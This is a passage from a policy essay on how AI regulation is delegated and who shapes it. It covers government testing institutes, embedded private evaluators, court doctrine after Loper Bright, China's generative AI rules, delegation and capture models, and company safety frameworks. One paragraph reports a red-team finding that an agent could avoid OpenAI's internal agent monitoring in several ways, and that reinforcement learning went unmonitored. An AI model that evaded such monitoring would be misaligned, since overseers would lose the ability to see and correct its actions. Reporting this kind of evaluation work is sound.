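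Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, collected every state law enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the US health program for poor people. Studying a single subject holds complexity roughly constant. Their theory includes a legislature's capacity to write detailed laws, which is close to *c* in the extension above. A legislature with well-paid members and plenty of staff can learn a subject more easily than one that meets for a few months a year, so it should delegate less. The theory also includes conflict with the agency, conflict between the two chambers, and whether legislators have other ways to control officials.

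Their book, *Deliberate Discretion* (2002), has a European example that complexity does not explain as easily. Ireland and Germany both passed laws against sexual harassment, but Ireland's was precise and Germany's was vague, though the subject was no more technical in either country. For AI, this suggests that California's legislature and a part-time one could give regulators very different amounts of discretion, even if both were responding to the same models and experts.

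### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-developed version of this argument for AI. It argues that governments should begin with broad principles and let regulators turn them into specific rules as knowledge grows. Its example of a principle is "AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule might instead require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Companies can tell more easily whether they have followed a rule, and governments can enforce it more cheaply. But a rule can go out of date, or encourage companies to meet its wording without making anything safer.

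Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments mostly start with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers follow them, and urgently build expertise inside government. They expected regulation to become more rule-based over time, but said some requirements could be rules from the start because the right level of detail differs between safety practices.

The proposal depends on a judgment about what developers and regulators each know. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought that developers were best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives differed from the public interest, and that regulators had limited expertise and information. They also thought that regulators could judge whether a company's practices were adequate before they could write detailed rules of their own. But a company that designs a safety test also chooses what the regulator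 can assess. At the start of this process, developers' technical staff make most of the decisions about how to measure safety. Regulators can take over those decisions only if they learn enough to make them.

Regulators lacked technical knowledge, and so did everyone else. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technology available to carry them out. The EU's AI Act required tests under "standardised protocols", but for many risks no tests existed, and researchers disagreed about how far to trust existing tests. Governments had set thresholds based on training computation but had no way to check whether someone was training a large model. In terms of the model, τ² was large, and a bigger budget could not have bought an agency the missing knowledge right away.

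Governments have since adopted different parts of the proposal. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws with broad duties. The United Kingdom built expertise but gave its AI institute no frontier law to enforce. The EU's AI Office has both legal powers and technical staff. The US federal government has a technical center with a small budget and no power to compel developers.

### What government institutes can find out

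The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and advises the government. Its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, both describe an agency with little money or authority.

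| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total staff |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million in 2026 including a government loan |
| Power to demand a model or block its release | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
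| Publication | Publishes research on AI capabilities and risks | The administration halted its model assessment reports in June 2026 |

The staff and budget figures for the UK come from the AI Security Institute itself. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

There is good evidence that a government body can learn things developers have missed. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that the US center found. The US center does, however, have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and early access to models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the center's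 parent institute, NIST, reports that the center has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The cost of good testing is a serious obstacle. In July 2026, the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator on a small budget might therefore run a test properly and still conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

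Governments also compete with AI companies for the few people who can do this work. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. A House committee had unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would need closer to $100 million.

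Outside companies also supply some of the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the AI data company Scale published a test of chemistry risks in October 2026 through a partnership with the US center. Meta, which develops its own models, had bought a 49% stake in Scale the year before. Meta's stake doesn't make the test a bad one, but a government can run an evaluation it didn't design.

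AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by AP, says there is no standard way to test how safely they act in the real world. A test might confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Knowledge alone does not put a regulator in charge. Car safety regulators in the US crash vehicles into walls, publish the results and set standards that manufacturers must meet. Neither the federal government nor AI companies have to follow the US center's advice. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the administration restricted them, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Gersen describes research suggesting that agencies invest in expertise when new information could change what they decide. An institute with no power to make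 decisions therefore has less reason to invest in expertise, and Congress has less reason to fund it.

It is also unclear whose preferences the agency would follow. The center's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes serving as industry's main point of contact in government and helping to protect US technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. According to AP, officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear its findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Delegation theory suggests that legislators who disagree with the White House will be more reluctant to give such an agency power.

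### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now have some of the access that government institutes lack. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom governments station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

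OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

The first results show that access matters. Before OpenAI announced those agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how it monitored AI agents inside the company. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, one kind of training, when the tests began. A regulator reading OpenAI's published safety documents would have had trouble discovering that.

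METR's work at Anthropic shows the limits of outside assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders could not check that evidence. METR could still tell readers about the redactions, and it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

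AI evaluators lack the legal power of bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss. AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as AP notes. A government agency with the right to demand documents could read the redacted evidence and keep it secret from competitors, which would answer Anthropic's objection. The agency would also need enough experts to understand the evidence.

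### Who interprets the law after Loper Bright

Legislators who delegate to a US federal agency also have to consider the courts. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, and they can consider an agency's view but don't have to accept it.

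Suppose Congress passed the Safety Plan Act for developers of "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Before 2024, a company challenging the threshold would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable. Now it can try to persuade a judge that another reading is better. At oral argument in the case that changed the standard, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as an example, suggesting that Congress would not want courts to fill gaps in a law on a subject whose future Congress could barely predict.

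Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave technical decisions to agencies if it does so expressly. If a law tells an agency to define "frontier model", judges still have to check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons, but they should not choose the definition themselves. They also still defer considerably to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether a toxin test is reliable. The ruling therefore matters most when Congress is vague about what it has delegated. The Pacific Legal Foundation expected such rulings to make Congress write more specific laws. Congress could also leave the details vague and specify only which agency will decide them.

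Older laws are a weaker basis for regulating AI because legislators wrote them before modern AI existed. Even under *Chevron*, Gersen notes, judges and scholars disagreed about whether courts should defer to an agency's interpretation of the limits of its own authority. Agencies sometimes claim too little power, as when the Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases. Today an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI must persuade a court that its reading is the best one. The decision overruling *Chevron* does not govern how state courts read state laws, and all the US frontier AI laws passed so far are state laws.

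### Rules written by an agency in China

In China, by comparison, an agency can write binding AI rules without worrying about an election. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI for comment. It issued the final version in July with six other government bodies, including the science and industry ministries.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final measures |
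|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Services offered to the public in mainland China; research and internal use are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
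| When a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove the content, correct the model and report the case; no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan for some violations | No separate fines; existing laws apply |

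No developer could guarantee that a model's output would always be true, so a strict reading of the draft would have banned the technology. Companies could meet the requirements in the final version, which was much closer to what they wanted. But it kept the political requirement that output uphold "core socialist values".

The two texts do not show who persuaded the agency to change its mind. Companies had an interest in softer rules, but so did ministries that wanted China to compete with the United States. Public attention may also have mattered, since Chinese leaders care a great deal about what could cause unrest. The case shows that an agency with nearly all the formal power can still soften its rules when its first draft requires something the technology cannot do.

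The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies still write most of the binding rules. They usually publish a draft, take comments and issue a final version. The national legislature sets broader terms. When it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added a general article on AI and left the specifics to others.

Much of the technical detail is in standards from a national committee, TC260, whose members include technology companies. Under its 2024 standard for generative AI, providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When they test a sample of these questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Providers can run the tests themselves or hire someone else, and they submit the results when they register a service with the authorities.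 Officials can then test the service before approving it. The government can still refuse approval, but companies help write the standard, build the question banks and often assess the answers first.

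## The view that complexity leaves developers' technical staff in charge

Delegation theory assumes that an agency can learn what legislators do not know. If only the regulated company can learn it, delegation changes who issues the rule, but the company's employees still determine its content.

This argument is strongest for the decision about how to measure risk. Suppose an agency has full legal power over the toxin test in the Safety Plan Act and can approve the developer's test, reject it or write another. To write a better one, its officials need to know which questions separate a model that could help a poisoner from one that repeats a textbook, and how much the score rises when the model gets more time or better tools. The engineers who built the model are most likely to know this. If officials reject the engineers' test without that knowledge, they may replace it with a worse one,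 so they seldom have a good reason to reject it. The judges and legislators who oversee the agency would have to ask the same engineers whether it had chosen well.

*Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006) describes how US regulators relied on companies' judgment in this way long before frontier AI. For example, they told financial companies to protect customers' data but left each company to identify the dangers and choose a response. Risks differ from firm to firm, and firms hold most of the information about them. Bamberger compares this to Congress leaving gaps in a statute for an agency to fill. But an agency has to justify its choices to courts and the public, while a company can make the same kind of choice through internal routines that outsiders never see.

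### McCarty's model

Nolan McCarty's work on this problem grew out of the debate after the financial crisis. His chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) recounts that some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while their opponents wanted the government to stay out. The Dodd-Frank Act took a middle course. It left the industry's basic structure alone and gave agencies more power and capacity to monitor it, which can work only if the agencies understand what they observe.

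McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), models an industry that officials find very hard to understand without the industry's help:

1. A legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate a firm.
2. The firm, which knows far more than anyone else about what different policies would do, decides how much to invest in regulating itself.
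3. The agency monitors the firm's efforts and has no other way to learn about the subject.
4. The agency regulates the firm using what it has learned.

The model's main result is that outcomes move toward the firm's preferences as policy becomes more complex. The model also predicts that the firm will invest less in self-regulation if the agency wants something different from the firm, because the firm fears the agency will use the results to impose a policy the firm dislikes.

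The legislature must therefore choose between an agency that shares the public's aims, which may frighten the firm into learning less, and one that sympathizes with the firm, which will learn more but ask for less. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book that contains the 2013 chapter, reports that McCarty found a legislature might prefer the sympathetic agency. Delegation theory, by contrast, usually predicts that legislators will choose an agency whose aims are close to their own.

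Wallach doubts the chapter's assumptions that enough spending will reveal a policy's effects and that firms fully understand the harm they do to others. AI developers lack that understanding. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that tests did not yet exist for many AI risks. Developers' advantage is therefore that they have the models, computing power and staff to find out first how dangerous their models are, not that they already know and are keeping it to themselves.

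### How much bias an agency will accept

A short calculation, which is my illustration and not part of McCarty's article, shows why uncertainty helps the firm. As in the basic delegation model, an agency that relies on its own best guess has an expected loss of σ². The firm can predict the outcome exactly and proposes a rule that misses the agency's goal by *f*, the firm's bias. Accepting the rule gives the agency a loss of *f*², so it accepts whenever *f*² is less than σ².

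In the toxin test, the company wants a cut-off that is somewhat too high, and the agency's best guess is 60.

| Right cut-off (each equally likely) | Loss if the agency guesses 60 (σ²) | Bias the agency will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 59 or 61 | 1 | Anything under 1 point |
| 58 or 62 | 4 | Anything under 2 points |
| 56 or 64 | 16 | Anything under 4 points |

As the agency's uncertainty grows, the company can ask for more. The agency would be right to accept each time, since acting on its own guess would turn out worse on average.

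The result changes if the agency has a better alternative than guessing. If it can forbid the model's release until it is satisfied, and the delay harms the public by only 1 on the same scale, it will refuse any bias above one point, however uncertain it is. Formal authority still matters when using it does little harm, but forbidding a model that millions of people want may harm the public by much more than 1.

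The example also shows why a company might avoid learning too much. Suppose the agency knows that the company always proposes a cut-off 1.5 points too high. When the company proposes 63.5, the agency can work out that the right cut-off is 62 and write that into the rule. The company paid for research that the agency used against it, so it has less reason to do such research again.

### When closer monitoring produces less information

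Bank regulators rely on banks' own risk models to decide how much capital some banks must hold. Banks have an incentive to show regulators models that make their loans look safe. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) cites a study of German banks by Behn, Haselmann and Vig. The banks reported lower chances of default on loans whose capital requirements came from their own models than on loans still under the older method. Yet they charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, and more of those loans defaulted.

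Leitner and Yilmaz found that making banks reveal every model they build can backfire, even when monitoring costs the regulator nothing. In their example, a bank that owes $1 can invest $1 in a project that returns either $2 or nothing. The project's chance of success depends on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in.

| Situation | Chance of success | Project's overall value | Gain to the bank's shareholders |
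|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in situation 4. Shareholders want it to invest in situation 2 as well, because the bank's lenders would bear much of the loss if the project failed. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation exactly, or a crude one that shows only whether the bank is in situation 1.

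If the regulator sees every model the bank builds, it uses the detailed model and allows investment only in situation 4, and shareholders can expect 15 cents. If the bank builds only the crude model, the regulator allows investment in situations 2, 3 and 4, which are worthwhile on average, and shareholders can expect 18.5 cents. The bank therefore builds only the crude model. If the regulator does not look for other models, the bank builds both, shows the regulator the crude one and privately uses the detailed one to avoid situation 3. The expected overall value of its investments rises from 5 cents to 10 cents, so the regulator is better off not looking.

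If the bank owes only 80 cents, it builds the detailed model even when the regulator is watching, so monitoring doesn't always backfire. Full monitoring is generally best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from information. In the first case, the bank will produce the information anyway. In the second, the regulator would have to give up nearly all monitoring to encourage the bank to produce it. Better public models lead banks to produce more information of their own.

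If the same logic applies to AI, a developer that must report every alarming test result has a reason to run fewer or cruder tests. The effect probably differs between risks. Companies can sell a model that is good at finding security flaws, so they have a commercial reason to measure that skill, but they have less reason to measure how much a model helps with making toxins. The finding about public models suggests that government testing might also encourage developers to test more themselves. These predictions come from a model of banking, not from evidence about AI companies.

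### How safety frameworks began

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of specialists outside government writing material that later became part of AI regulation. The idea came from ARC Evals, the team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish such a framework. Anthropic (2023) called it a Responsible Scaling Policy and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach.

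A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme. A developer should state which dangerous capabilities its current protections could not handle and which tests would give early warning of them. It should be prepared to pause development if it could not improve its protections quickly. METR credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with many of the ideas.

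Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. The company had not yet written the protections for level 4, but promised to do so before its models reached level 3. It expected to revise the policy quickly.

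Politicians took an interest almost at once. By late October, METR could cite a speech by Britain's technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator, both of which discussed responsible scaling. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the approach.

METR called voluntary commitments insufficient and did not want companies' policies to replace regulation. It thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves. But it hoped that companies' tested practices, and the people who had carried them out, would become "immensely valuable resources" for later rules. If regulators start from those practices and hire those people, technical staff will have shaped the rules without needing legal authority.

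### Who wrote "Frontier AI Regulation"

Some developers' employees were also directly helping to design regulation. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments create safety standards for the most capable models, enforce them, and require developers to register and report information. They discussed giving a regulator the power to punish violations or to license models before release.

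Seven of the 24 authors worked at AI developers: three at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI. Another author, a professor in Toronto, also listed an OpenAI affiliation, and a Harvard researcher had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The others came mainly from universities and research institutes, and two worked at a law firm. Three authors had leading roles in both the research and the writing, and two of them worked at OpenAI.

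Anderljung and colleagues considered self-regulation unlikely to be enough. Their proposal could be read as employees using their knowledge to recommend constraints on their own companies. A more suspicious reading is that large companies benefit from licensing because smaller competitors would struggle to get a license. The author list doesn't show which reading is right, because the paper notes that being listed did not mean that an author endorsed every claim, or that an author's employer endorsed any of them.

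The paper also helped define the subject. It described frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and suggested that regulators might at first identify them by the computing power used in training. It acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a law.

Two of them, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, later worked on *From Principles to Rules* and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, when they wrote the safety cases paper. The specialists who supplied early ideas for frontier regulation were a small group, and only some of them worked for the companies.

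### Safety frameworks in 2026

At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Amazon's covers the spread of these weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research.

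The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the conditional promises in these documents "if-then commitments". In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Companies wrote many of these measures as voluntary commitments, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that rely on frameworks.

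Developers also decide when to revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place, such as a companion document. But developers also added 173 commitments, and if every addition counts as making a framework stricter, slightly more than half of all the changes made the frameworks stricter.

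Developers explained eight of the revisions, but their explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. The share was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in one revision. That revision changed a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the new one mentioned only "historical rates".

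In an earlier version of its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with the thresholds and safeguards to be decided in a later version. Zhu found that version 3.0 removed this promise and that Anthropic's explanation of the revision did not mention the removal. Anthropic has been more open about other revisions, publishing marked-up texts that show every edit for five of the seven.

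Language models did much of the coding for Zhu's study, and no second person coded the changes independently. The study also makes no comparison with other industries and gives every significant change equal weight. Still, its examples show how a developer can change what its framework requires while the law that refers to the framework stays the same.

### What policy experts told interviewers

For Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the lead author interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry influenced US policy. The 17 interviews included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, a few of them in Europe. These were the four most common answers:

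| Form of influence | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer policymakers toward certain problems, evidence or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information, share it selectively or mislead | 9 |

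Agenda-setting, which includes choosing the default standards and measurements, is close to the way technical staff gain power in this view. Some interviewees thought announcements such as Anthropic's framework set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to fight over technical details, where officials were arguing on the companies' terms. Companies can win these arguments without saying anything false. A UK think tank expert said treating AI policy as a technical matter can exclude groups that have a stake in it but no engineers.

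Companies also supply some of the government's own expertise by funding positions for people with technical backgrounds. The former staffer said more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the experts were protecting companies or because they recognized unworkable ideas.

Interviews are a reasonable way to study private meetings, but they record what people believe about influence and cannot show what a law would have said without that influence. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working at a company that developed general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a list of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, which may have affected the answers. The counts show how often people named a form of influence, not how well it worked. The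 interviews took place before any US state had passed a law on frontier AI. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

### Better-informed rules or capture

The same features of this arrangement can support a defense of it or an accusation of capture.

| Feature | In defense | The capture objection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers' staff know which tests suit a particular model | They also decide much of what regulators get to see |
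| Revision | A company can correct a bad test much faster than a legislature can | It can weaken a good test just as fast, and outsiders may not notice |
| Practice | Companies find out what works before governments make it compulsory | Governments may adopt whatever companies already do |
| Incentives | Unworkable rules are bad for companies, so they have a reason to give useful advice | Good rules may also cost them money |

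Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases as a way to use developers' knowledge without simply trusting the developers. In a safety case, the developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The starting assumption is that the model is unsafe, so the burden of proof falls on the developer, which has the information. The developer can still choose the tests, but it has to explain why passing them means the risk is acceptable. Reviewers still need enough skill to find the weak points, and Buhl and colleagues list building that capacity among the problems to solve. Critics in other industries say safety cases can create false confidence because they are hard to write well or review properly.

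*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, but it is harder to show that capture has happened. Wallach discusses a strict definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book that includes McCarty's chapter. Their definition requires evidence that an industry deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest. An agency that accepts a developer's test because nobody has a better one would not count as captured under that definition, even if the test is too lenient. Wallach also criticizes studies that cannot distinguish capture from cases where companies had the better argument.

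A practical way to tell the difference would be to compare a developer's test with the one that equally informed outside experts would choose. Carpenter and Moss, in a summary hosted by the Tobin Project, list diverse and independent experts among the remedies for capture. In the toxin test illustration, such experts would reduce σ² and therefore the bias that an agency has to accept. Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could play this role if they can tell the agency what they find.

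### Technical staff, executives and lobbyists

McCarty's model treats the firm as a single actor, but its engineers, executives and lobbyists may want different things. A company may therefore get the rule it wants without its technical staff having chosen that rule. Inside the company, too, those with authority depend on others' knowledge. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's framework, but the directors rely on employees to run the tests and explain the results.

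Staff may want more regulation than their employers do. Employees of several developers helped write a paper that discussed licensing frontier models. In contrast, Wei and colleagues report that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. One interviewee thought people with more selfish aims could take over the positions of those in the industry who sincerely wanted regulation.

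Even well-meaning technical staff are not neutral experts. Bamberger argues that companies organize work around their main goals, and that the resulting routines can filter out information about risks that do not fit those goals. Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund led by two Nobel-winning economists, failed after badly underestimating its risks.

Executives can also appeal to their engineers' expertise. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said executives who opposed regulation promoted the idea that people who build AI understand it and therefore do not fear it. Another said some of the prominent people whose views companies promoted might not understand the technology.

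People also move between these roles. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote a chapter for Carpenter and Moss's book on how health agencies overcame industry opposition thanks to their reputation for neutral science. He later became a justice of the California Supreme Court, and Anthropic has since announced his appointment as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment shows that a company can hire expertise in regulation as well as in engineering, but it is not evidence of capture.

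The content of a law can help to separate these kinds of influence. If legislators adopt a demanding test that engineers designed, despite objections from the companies' lobbyists, technical staff have shaped the rule through their knowledge. If legislators adopt the test but set the threshold so high that no current model reaches it, the staff still supplied the knowledge, but the choice of threshold mattered more and probably reflects the company's political power.

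## The view that presidents, parties and money matter more

President Trump revoked President Biden's order on reporting safety tests fifteen months after Biden signed it. The obvious explanation is that Republicans had won the presidency. Technical complexity cannot explain the change, because frontier models had not become simpler in that time, and nobody has shown that public attention explains it.

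People who hold this view think that who wins office, and who paid for the campaign, explains more about AI rules than salience or complexity does. Presidents choose agency heads and can send government lawyers to court. The Trump administration halted the US testing center's model assessment reports without a vote in Congress. Parties give legislators a position on subjects they know little about, and money affects which legislators get elected.

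Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's political spending affects who can run for office and whether the winners support bills that their donors oppose. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to groups that do not disclose their donors and to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates. The center itself wants much stricter limits on political money, and the size of a donation does not show what the donor got for it.

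### How existing conflicts absorb AI

*Seductive Salience*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that advocates who want more attention on AI will not get the rules they want from it. When politicians notice that voters care about AI, they connect it to their existing fights. Senator Bernie Sanders, who campaigns against corporate power, began to support a pause in AI development. Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of large technology companies, began to criticize AI developers. The success of their proposals then depends less on the merits than on how voters feel about the economy, corporations or the president. If unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI, voters may still blame AI and support a tax on it.

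Culpepper expects business to lose power as salience rises. Leicht could accept that, but argues that the advocates who raised the salience may not gain the power business loses. A broad coalition can block a proposal without agreeing on anything else. Opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear an AI catastrophe, and a shared dislike of the ban was enough. They would have had much more trouble agreeing on a test for dangerous models.

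Leicht therefore advises advocates to settle policies that need precision, such as frontier safety rules, before the public becomes interested. Policies such as large-scale redistribution to displaced workers cannot pass without public attention, so advocates should prepare good versions early. Leicht admits that settling frontier safety rules first would delay the public's say on them. It would also move the bargaining out of public view, where Culpepper expects companies to do best. Leicht replies that supporters of regulation are well funded and already have access to policymakers, unlike the small groups that once fought the tobacco industry.

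### How AI became partisan in state legislatures

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state lawmaking before the parties had settled positions on AI. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

Among legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed on how to respond, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The gap between them also varied by use. For police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while for self-driving vehicles the figures were 28% and 31%.

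The researchers also followed the debates over AI laws in three states.

| Law | Main subject of debate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Whether the public could inspect the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI review of job interview videos | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the hiring law | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
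| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition by police and schools | Accuracy, bias and other risks | Some Republicans in favor |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to. Sponsors can influence which area that is, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

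Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias existed in these systems, so the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and kept the public's right to inspect them. The legislators also doubted that anyone could validate such software properly, and the amendment removed that problem too, so it was not clearly a victory for party politics over technical considerations. Bipartisan agreement may have been possible partly because the final bill avoided the hardest decision about measurement.

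An older industry, bail insurance, also influenced the bill. Insurers lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, which the software was meant to help courts do. The head of their trade association helped draft and amend the bill. Neither public attention nor AI developers' knowledge explains that influence.

All five measures became law, so the study cannot show how many bills failed because of partisanship. None dealt with frontier models, and all predate ChatGPT's public release. The cases do show that legislators facing similarly complex software can divide along party lines or vote together, depending on which existing political dispute a bill resembles.

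### Politicizing AI can discourage action

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a party's supporters become more active on an issue when the party takes it up. The survey experiment covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, expected them to harm workers, and wanted the government to do something. The experiment tested competing political narratives about the economic effects, then measured respondents' policy views and willingness to sign petitions on Change.org.

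The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to engage in political action. Support for the most extreme petitions fell, which reduced polarization. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why politicians have hesitated to make AI a major issue. They also weaken part of the argument that salience gives voters power, because people can want a policy more while doing less to get it.

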